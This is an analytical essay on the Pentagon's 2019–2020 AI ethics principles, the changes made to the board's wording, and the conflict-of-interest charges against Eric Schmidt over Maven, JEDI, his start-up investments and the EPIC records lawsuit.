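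According to Defense Daily (2019), Schmidt proposed wording that would allow either a human or an automatic system to disengage or deactivate an AI system, and the board agreed. Klare's comparison of the earlier and final texts matches that account, since the final version requires "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". VentureBeat reported an amendment that mentioned only human disengagement, but the board did not publish that wording.

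Schmidt's compromise gave Hillis less than he had asked for, because a system with an automatic cutoff and no human switch would satisfy it. McQuade told reporters afterward that deactivating a system mattered more than whether a person or a machine did it. The board argued in a footnote that because some existing weapons without AI cannot be called back after a certain point, a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". That argument is fair for a missile in flight but much weaker for software like the vehicle program, which somebody can turn off.

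Schmidt's remarks were stricter than the text he had proposed. Federal News Network quotes him as saying there was a line that "should not be crossed", because crossing it would violate human control and human responsibility, whereas the board conceded in its report that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time.

### How the Pentagon changed the wording

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* credits the board for the principles but does not explain the Pentagon's changes to them. The board had written what people and the Pentagon "should" do. The Pentagon's most general change was to replace "should" with "will", which made the principles firmer.

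| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise judgment and are responsible for outcomes as well as use | "DoD personnel" exercise judgment "and care"; outcomes not mentioned | Tighter on care, looser on outcomes; contractors drop out |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias | Looser, since some bias may remain; also broader, since the bias need not harm anyone |
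| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand them | Tighter if that includes commanders and operators, but the Pentagon decides who is relevant |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and "robustness" | Test safety, security and "effectiveness" | Looser on how a system copes with unfamiliar conditions |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown; names escalation as a danger | Ability to "disengage or deactivate"; escalation not mentioned | Looser on who or what can stop a system; broader on what it must avoid, now any "unintended consequences" |

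The Pentagon removed the words "human or automated" from the governable principle, which undid the amendment of 31 October and returned the passage on shutdown almost to the draft that Hillis had objected to. The removal made little practical difference, because the board's text had already allowed a purely automatic cutoff, but it took out the principle's only reference to a human. The Washington Times (2020) nevertheless described the adopted version as a policy that a human monitor could override the technology at all times, which is more than the Pentagon promised.

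Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" could matter more. The vehicle program might be highly effective in ordinary conditions but fail as soon as an enemy covered its trucks with unfamiliar netting. A test of effectiveness could miss this failure unless officials thought to include such netting.

In the Pentagon's announcement, Schmidt welcomed the adopted version without mentioning the changes. He praised Defense Secretary Mark Esper's leadership and said the decision showed other countries that the United States was committed to ethics.

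### Putting the principles into practice

The board had sent 12 supporting recommendations with the principles, separate from the 12 it made in 2017.

- **Oversight:** adopt the principles formally, set up a senior steering committee under the deputy secretary, rank uses of AI by risk, and have the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center check that the Pentagon applies the principles.
- **Skills:** develop AI engineering as a discipline and train staff at every level.
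- **Research:** study how AI affects deterrence and escalation, make results easier to reproduce, and fund university work on AI safety.
- **Testing:** create benchmarks for reliability and improve test methods.
- **Outside contact:** hold an annual conference on AI safety.

Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* predicted that the Pentagon would carry out many of the board's recommendations. The Pentagon carried out the first by adopting the principles, and made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for applying them. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reports that an AI Executive Steering Group had a subgroup for applying the principles, which is close to the committee the board wanted. The group was also due to work on procurement rules, technical safeguards, risk and training. Officials would not name its members or the person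 leading the work. Most of this was still only planned in February 2020. Neither the Pentagon's announcement nor Nextgov's report mentions the university program or the annual conference.

### Objections and replies

Some people told the board that international law should ban autonomous weapons before they spread. The Arms Control Association asked more narrowly that autonomous systems shut down automatically if they lose contact with their operators. The board included neither proposal in its principles. It stated that it did not intend to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities, that the law of war already applies to new technology, and that AI, like electricity, is neither good nor bad in itself. These critics were asking whether a machine should choose whom to attack, not whether to ban AI, so the comparison with electricity did not address their concern. The board left their question to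 the 2012 directive.

A second complaint was vagueness. The word "appropriate" appears in two of the five principles, in both the board's version and the Pentagon's. In its defense, the board cited a statement American diplomats made at arms talks in 2016, which argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon because the right level depends on what the weapon does, how its operator controls it and how close civilians are. I find this persuasive for a policy that has to cover both hospital software and missiles. But the principles do not specify who sets the level for each system, and they set no minimum. An analyst with two seconds to check each flagged vehicle and one with two minutes could both be exercising "appropriate" judgment.

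The lack of enforcement is harder to defend. The board could only advise, and the Pentagon added no penalties when it adopted the principles. Shanahan said the Pentagon was considering "non-obligatory language in contracts" that would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said. *Taming the Killer Robot* describes the principles as self-regulation and notes that the Pentagon's contractors had made no equivalent effort. Officials did promise not to field systems that failed to meet the principles, which would be a serious sanction, but they had not yet settled who would be responsible at each stage from writing the software to fielding it.

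### Later use and present standing

The principles have had some practical effect. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a team that applied later Pentagon guidelines for AI developers to a program for reading x-rays. The team realized that the program could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, so they tested it on rare types of image. The equitable and reliable principles call for this kind of check, although a careful medical team might have made it anyway.

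The Pentagon gave the principles more weight in January 2023, when it reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the weapons that had worried campaigners most. The new version requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the principles.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for AI models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Legality is a lower standard than the five principles, since a system can be lawful to use even if nobody can trace how it reached its results. The Pentagon's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection, with a notice that some information may be outdated. The notice does not repeal the principles, but the 2026 strategy gives companies that sell AI to the Pentagon less reason to treat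 them as a condition of doing business.

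## The conflict-of-interest charge

Alphabet sold much of what the board urged the Pentagon to buy, including cloud computing and machine learning. Schmidt chaired both the company and the board for almost two years, and he kept billions of dollars in Alphabet shares after that. Critics said he was advising one of his own customers. Their case has three premises:

1. Schmidt stood to gain from what he and the board urged.
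2. His post gave him access or influence that Alphabet's competitors lacked.
3. The safeguards against conflicts of interest did not work.

All three could be true without Schmidt having broken the law, which is narrower than the charge.

### What the law forbids

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids government employees to take part "personally and substantially" in any particular matter that affects their finances. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted this test from a Pentagon ethics guide in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The statute covers special government employees, such as the board's members, as well as full-time staff. Offenders risk up to five years in prison or a civil penalty, which in 2022 could reach $110,107 per violation.

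A particular matter is a decision, such as awarding a contract, that focuses on specific parties or a distinct group. Helping the Pentagon choose between Google and Amazon would be a particular matter, while telling it to use more cloud computing is broad policy. An adviser who held stock in Google's parent company would have to recuse himself from the choice between the two companies. The Pentagon has its advisers sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that may affect the interests they have disclosed.

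An adviser who obeys the law can also appear to have a conflict of interest if outsiders have good reason to doubt his impartiality. Unequal access is a separate problem. A company that learns what a customer needs before its competitors do has an advantage, whatever its executive intended.

### What Schmidt stood to gain

Schmidt's ties to Alphabet loosened in stages while he held his advisory posts.

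| Period | Role at Alphabet | Advisory posts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to the turn of 2018 | Executive chairman | Board |
| Turn of 2018 to June 2019 | Director | Board; commission from November 2018 |
| June 2019 into 2020 | Adviser on $1 a year, with two assistants at Google's headquarters | Board and commission |

Schmidt's shares mattered more than his titles. In May 2020 The New York Times valued his Alphabet holding at $5.3 billion, about two-fifths of his $13 billion fortune. He had also invested millions of dollars in more than half a dozen defense start-ups. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in Planet Labs, which sells satellite images to defense and intelligence agencies.

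Some of the advice could help Alphabet. Schmidt urged Mattis to adopt cloud computing, which Google sells. In 2019 Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice president, and Gilman Louie, a consultant to the board, warned in a paper that the United States might fall behind China in 5G mobile networks because companies could not use the necessary radio frequencies. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, wrote in *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* (2022) that Schmidt and Google wanted the Pentagon to share frequencies it reserved for the military, and that Alphabet stood to benefit from 5G. Fortune (2020) reported that Schmidt, still the board's chairman, was calling for billions of dollars more in federal money for AI research.

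Schmidt told The New York Times that he owed the country a debt for his wealth and wanted as many companies as possible to supply the military with software. His advice did favor a whole industry, including Alphabet's competitors, and a general rise in spending on AI research is not a particular matter. The first premise is still true, but it would be true of almost anyone with enough experience of the industry to advise on it, so the other two premises matter more.

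### Access and the cloud contract

Bandler and colleagues reported that Schmidt originally needed approval from the Pentagon's chief of staff for each stop on every trip. Three unnamed sources said that after Schmidt asked for carte blanche, Mattis lifted that requirement and let the board's members go anywhere and talk to anybody about all but the most secret programs. Current and former officials called such access unheard-of for executives or directors of companies that sell to the government.

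The Pentagon denied that Mattis had extended Schmidt's privileges, which it described as "no more and no less" than under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary, Dana White, said that all the board's members had full access because they needed it to do their job, and that Mattis had insisted on it. Neither the Pentagon nor White disputed that Schmidt had access, and Alphabet's competitors could not attend his meetings.

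At one briefing Schmidt asked which company provided cloud services for a data project. The briefer said Amazon, and Schmidt asked whether the team had considered other providers. Roma Laster, the Pentagon employee responsible for the board's ethics, wrote in a memo that the question was a "point of concern" because Schmidt chaired a major cloud provider.

This falls well short of the legal test. Schmidt asked a question, and the published accounts give no sign that he took part in a decision about the contract or that the team changed providers. An adviser on technology could have asked it for good reasons. But the chairman of Alphabet was asking a customer about a competitor in a meeting the competitor could not attend. This looked bad and was a real case of unequal access, and Schmidt could easily have left the question to a colleague with no stake in the answer.

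The board had a looser link to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a plan to move the Pentagon's computing to the cloud under a ten-year contract worth $10 billion. Schmidt had recommended cloud computing to Mattis, who visited Amazon and Google in the summer of 2017 and then told his staff to prepare a memo on making the move. Amazon's executives also urged Mattis to make it, and the investor Marc Andreessen told him on the same trip that he would be "stupid" not to.

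Chris Lynch, who led the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon unit of software engineers, wanted a single provider and thought only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could do the job. Google withdrew before the bidding closed, saying the Pentagon should split the work among several companies. By August 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were still bidding, so Alphabet did not profit from the contract that Schmidt's advice had helped prepare.

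Oracle, a losing bidder, sued over alleged conflicts of interest, and the judge ruled for the government. Public criticism centered on officials who had worked for or advised Amazon, not on Schmidt. In August 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general was still investigating whether officials had committed misconduct.

Amazon's case also shows that a company could reach the Secretary of Defense without a seat on the board. Jeff Bezos, whom the Pentagon had named to the board in 2016, never took the oath. He still talked with Mattis for about an hour at Amazon's headquarters in August 2017, and had dinner with him the following January, while officials were finishing the draft specifications for JEDI. Amazon said the dinner had nothing to do with the contract. Schmidt's access was unusually broad, since he could question people throughout the armed forces, but he was not the only technology executive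 with access to the Pentagon's leadership.

### Creech Air Force Base and Project Maven

In 2016 Schmidt visited the drone operations center at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. He watched video of a Predator drone destroying a truck, then saw dozens of people monitoring feeds from drones around the world. One of the visitors said that computers with image recognition software could do most of this work more efficiently and accurately. Just over a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract to help supply such software for Project Maven.

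Schmidt may have seen a market during the visit, but the order of events does not establish that he passed anything on to Google or that the Pentagon chose Google because of him. The accounts of what he knew are also hard to reconcile. In 2019 a person close to the board told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt had been unaware of his company's involvement in Maven. In 2020 Schmidt told The New York Times that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue the project and had testified to Congress about its merits. He said he had played no part in selecting Google and had avoided discussions of Maven because of the conflict-of-interest rules.

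The accounts that Schmidt knew nothing about the contract and that he recused himself from discussions of it can both be true only if he learned of Google's role later, perhaps after the company had won the work. It is unclear whether those discussions were at the Pentagon, at Google or both.

Maven comes closer to meeting the legal test than the cloud question does, because a contract is a particular matter. Whether it meets the test depends on what Schmidt did and knew. Encouraging the Pentagon to use image recognition before Google had any stake in the project would be ordinary advice, but pressing for Maven after learning that Google was working on it would be much more serious. The New York Times does not say when he encouraged the Pentagon. The money is an unlikely motive, since the entire subcontract was worth about 0.3 percent of Schmidt's Alphabet shares, though a foothold in military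 AI might have been worth far more to the company.

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the Maven contract would damage public trust in the company. They did not want their work to lead to lethal strikes, though military officials said Maven was not being used for lethal missions. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it later promised not to work on weapons. Jack Poulson, one of the protesters, said Schmidt had "very different goals and values than the engineers at his company".

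Palantir, Amazon Web Services and others continued the work on Maven, which is now a permanent military program, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2026). Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025, long after Schmidt had left.

### Roma Laster's complaint

Laster was a former Marine who had served as a military police officer in Somalia. As the board's designated federal officer, she had to make sure its members followed the law and the Pentagon's rules. In August 2017 she warned Mattis's chief of staff that Bezos was about to be sworn in without having completed a required background check. The Pentagon canceled the ceremony hours before it was due to begin. Amazon said officials had told the company that Bezos did not need a security clearance.

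Her dispute with Schmidt began when she asked how to carry out Mattis's instructions on travel. Three board members had ties to Google and two to the defense contractor United Technologies, and she worried that people would accuse the Pentagon of favoring those companies. According to the grievance she later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis. Her superiors told her to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again. Her boss said Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits".

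The Pentagon removed Laster from her work with the board in November 2017, though she kept a job in the department. A former official told Bandler and colleagues that she was removed because she had insisted that members follow the rules. The Pentagon denied her grievance. A supporter of the technology companies saw the affair as bureaucrats using rules to slow progress. Michael Bayer, who had worked with her when he chaired another advisory board, praised her "extraordinary character".

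Sources differ on when Laster complained about Schmidt. Marcuse, the board's executive director, told The New York Times it was in 2016. Bandler and colleagues place the cloud question after Mattis took office in January 2017. The grievance must be from 2017 or later, because it deals with Mattis's travel instructions. Laster may have complained more than once, or Marcuse may have had the wrong year.

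Marcuse said Schmidt had been "scrupulous and diligent" in avoiding conflicts. He had worked closely with Schmidt and was in a position to know, but by then he had taken a job at Google. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had followed the rules: "Everybody is rule-bound at the Pentagon, and we are too." He had declined to be interviewed by Bandler and colleagues, and Laster did not respond to the Times.

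The account of the threat comes from Laster's side, and the reasons for denying her grievance are not in either report. Even so, the Pentagon took an ethics official off the board after she had challenged its chairman, which is the best evidence that the safeguards failed. Neither her removal nor the denial of her grievance establishes whether Schmidt broke the conflict-of-interest law.

### Rebellion Defense and Beacon

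Schmidt owned his Alphabet shares before he joined the Defense Innovation Board, but he invested in Rebellion Defense while he was the board's chairman. Lynch had founded Rebellion after leaving the Pentagon to sell AI software to the military, including software for analyzing drone video. Schmidt invested about a month after he left Alphabet's board in June 2019, and by late August he was a director of Rebellion. Innovation Endeavors later put in more money. Schmidt remained chairman of the Defense Innovation Board for another year.

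Lynch said Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth, and Schmidt said he had not urged the Pentagon to buy from it. No published evidence contradicts them. But Schmidt chose to invest in a company that wanted to sell to the department he was advising, so the appearance of a conflict was worse than with Alphabet and easier to avoid.

Warren's letter, which relied on reporting by Protocol, also says that the Air Force selected Rebellion to receive up to $950 million in contracts for a system to share battlefield information. The letter does not say when the Air Force selected Rebellion or how much it paid. Duality Technologies, another company backed by Innovation Endeavors, won contracts from the research agency DARPA while Schmidt chaired the commission. The commission did not award contracts, and the letter does not connect Schmidt with these contract decisions.

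The charge is weaker in the case of Beacon, which uses AI in its freight management software. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had personally invested in the company. He had disclosed the investment to the government, but the public had not known of its connection with his advisory work. Warren's letter mentions no Pentagon contract with Beacon and no recommendation that would have favored it in particular. Schmidt followed the disclosure rules, but nobody outside the government could check whether officials had read his disclosure and, if necessary, told him to recuse himself.

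The Tech Transparency Project also raised a concern about a fund formed after the commission ended. The commission's final report had proposed a consortium to invest in technology companies, modeled on In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. In late 2021, several of Schmidt's associates formed America's Frontier Fund, which resembled the proposal and planned to invest both public and private money. Its chief executive was Louie, a former member of the commission. A draft press release listed Schmidt among the fund's directors and "anchor funders", though a later list of directors left him out. The Tech Transparency Project did not show that the fund had sent public money to any of Schmidt's companies.

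### The lawsuit over the commission's records

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy nonprofit, tried to find out what Schmidt had disclosed. It sued the commission, Schmidt as its chairman and the Pentagon on 27 September 2019. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing notices, agendas or minutes. EPIC argued that executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could use the commission to steer the government toward their own interests.

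Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the government to process EPIC's requests immediately, then ruled for EPIC twice on the law. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, 2019), he held on 3 December 2019 that the commission had to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress had called the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", the same words the act uses for bodies it covers. In the same 2018 law, Congress had exempted another commission from the act, but not this one.

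The government then argued that a body covered by the Freedom of Information Act could not also be a federal advisory committee. In a second opinion, on 1 June 2020, McFadden (2020) disagreed and ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. Both rulings were about openness, and neither decided whether Schmidt had a conflict of interest.

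The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) agreed to process a narrower request from EPIC, which included every member's financial and ethics disclosures. In November 2020, the commission's records showed that Schmidt's disclosure was 38 pages long. Such forms are usually no more than a dozen pages, according to EPIC (2021). The commission withheld all 38 pages, according to *Playing Both Sides*, which Winters (2022) wrote for EPIC.

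The length of the disclosure shows that Schmidt had many interests to declare, and declaring them counts slightly in his favor. Secrecy about such forms is also normal. The standard version, the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report* (2020), tells filers that officials will not release the information on request unless the law authorizes it. Schmidt may not have used this version, but either way, the public could not compare his holdings with the commission's recommendations.

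EPIC also obtained some of Schmidt's emails. In one batch, released by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021), he suggested that a draft discuss specialized AI chips and quantum computing, and he approved talking points calling for more federal research money. He did not mention his own investments. By 2022 he had invested in Sandbox AQ, an Alphabet spinoff working on AI and quantum technology, so the advice touched on fields in which he had or would have a stake. However, it concerned fields of research rather than a contract. EPIC and the government settled the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

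### Senator Warren's letter

Warren wrote to Austin on 13 December 2022, after the reports by CNBC and Protocol. She said Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission had urged a large increase in federal spending on AI research while he and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. She also quoted Schmidt as saying the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

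Her evidence supports the claim that Schmidt could benefit from the commission's advice, but a recommendation to raise research spending across the government is too broad to meet the legal test. She was also asking the wrong department about much of it. As McFadden noted in his first ruling, the commission was not part of the Pentagon, although Congress had funded it from the Pentagon's budget. Austin could be expected to answer for the board's ethics, but less so for the commission's.

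Warren's ten questions were nevertheless the right ones to fill the gaps in the record. She asked whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers, whether the Pentagon had known about Beacon and the investments of Innovation Endeavors, and whether it had told any advisers to recuse themselves or sell assets. She also asked whether the department had referred concerns to its inspector general, and whether Austin's 2021 review of advisory boards had changed any rules. *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022) gave 17 January 2023 as the deadline for a reply.

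Warren also promoted a bill that would make agencies publish advisers' ethics and recusal information, and put special government employees under the same ethics laws as other federal staff. The bill would have addressed the problem with Beacon and the 38-page form, which was that officials had information the public lacked.

None of these accounts includes a Pentagon response, an ethics waiver for Schmidt, an inspector general's finding about him or a rule change after the letter. In 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeated the criticism of his start-up investments but reported no official finding. These omissions do not clear Schmidt, since the Pentagon may have answered privately or never investigated.
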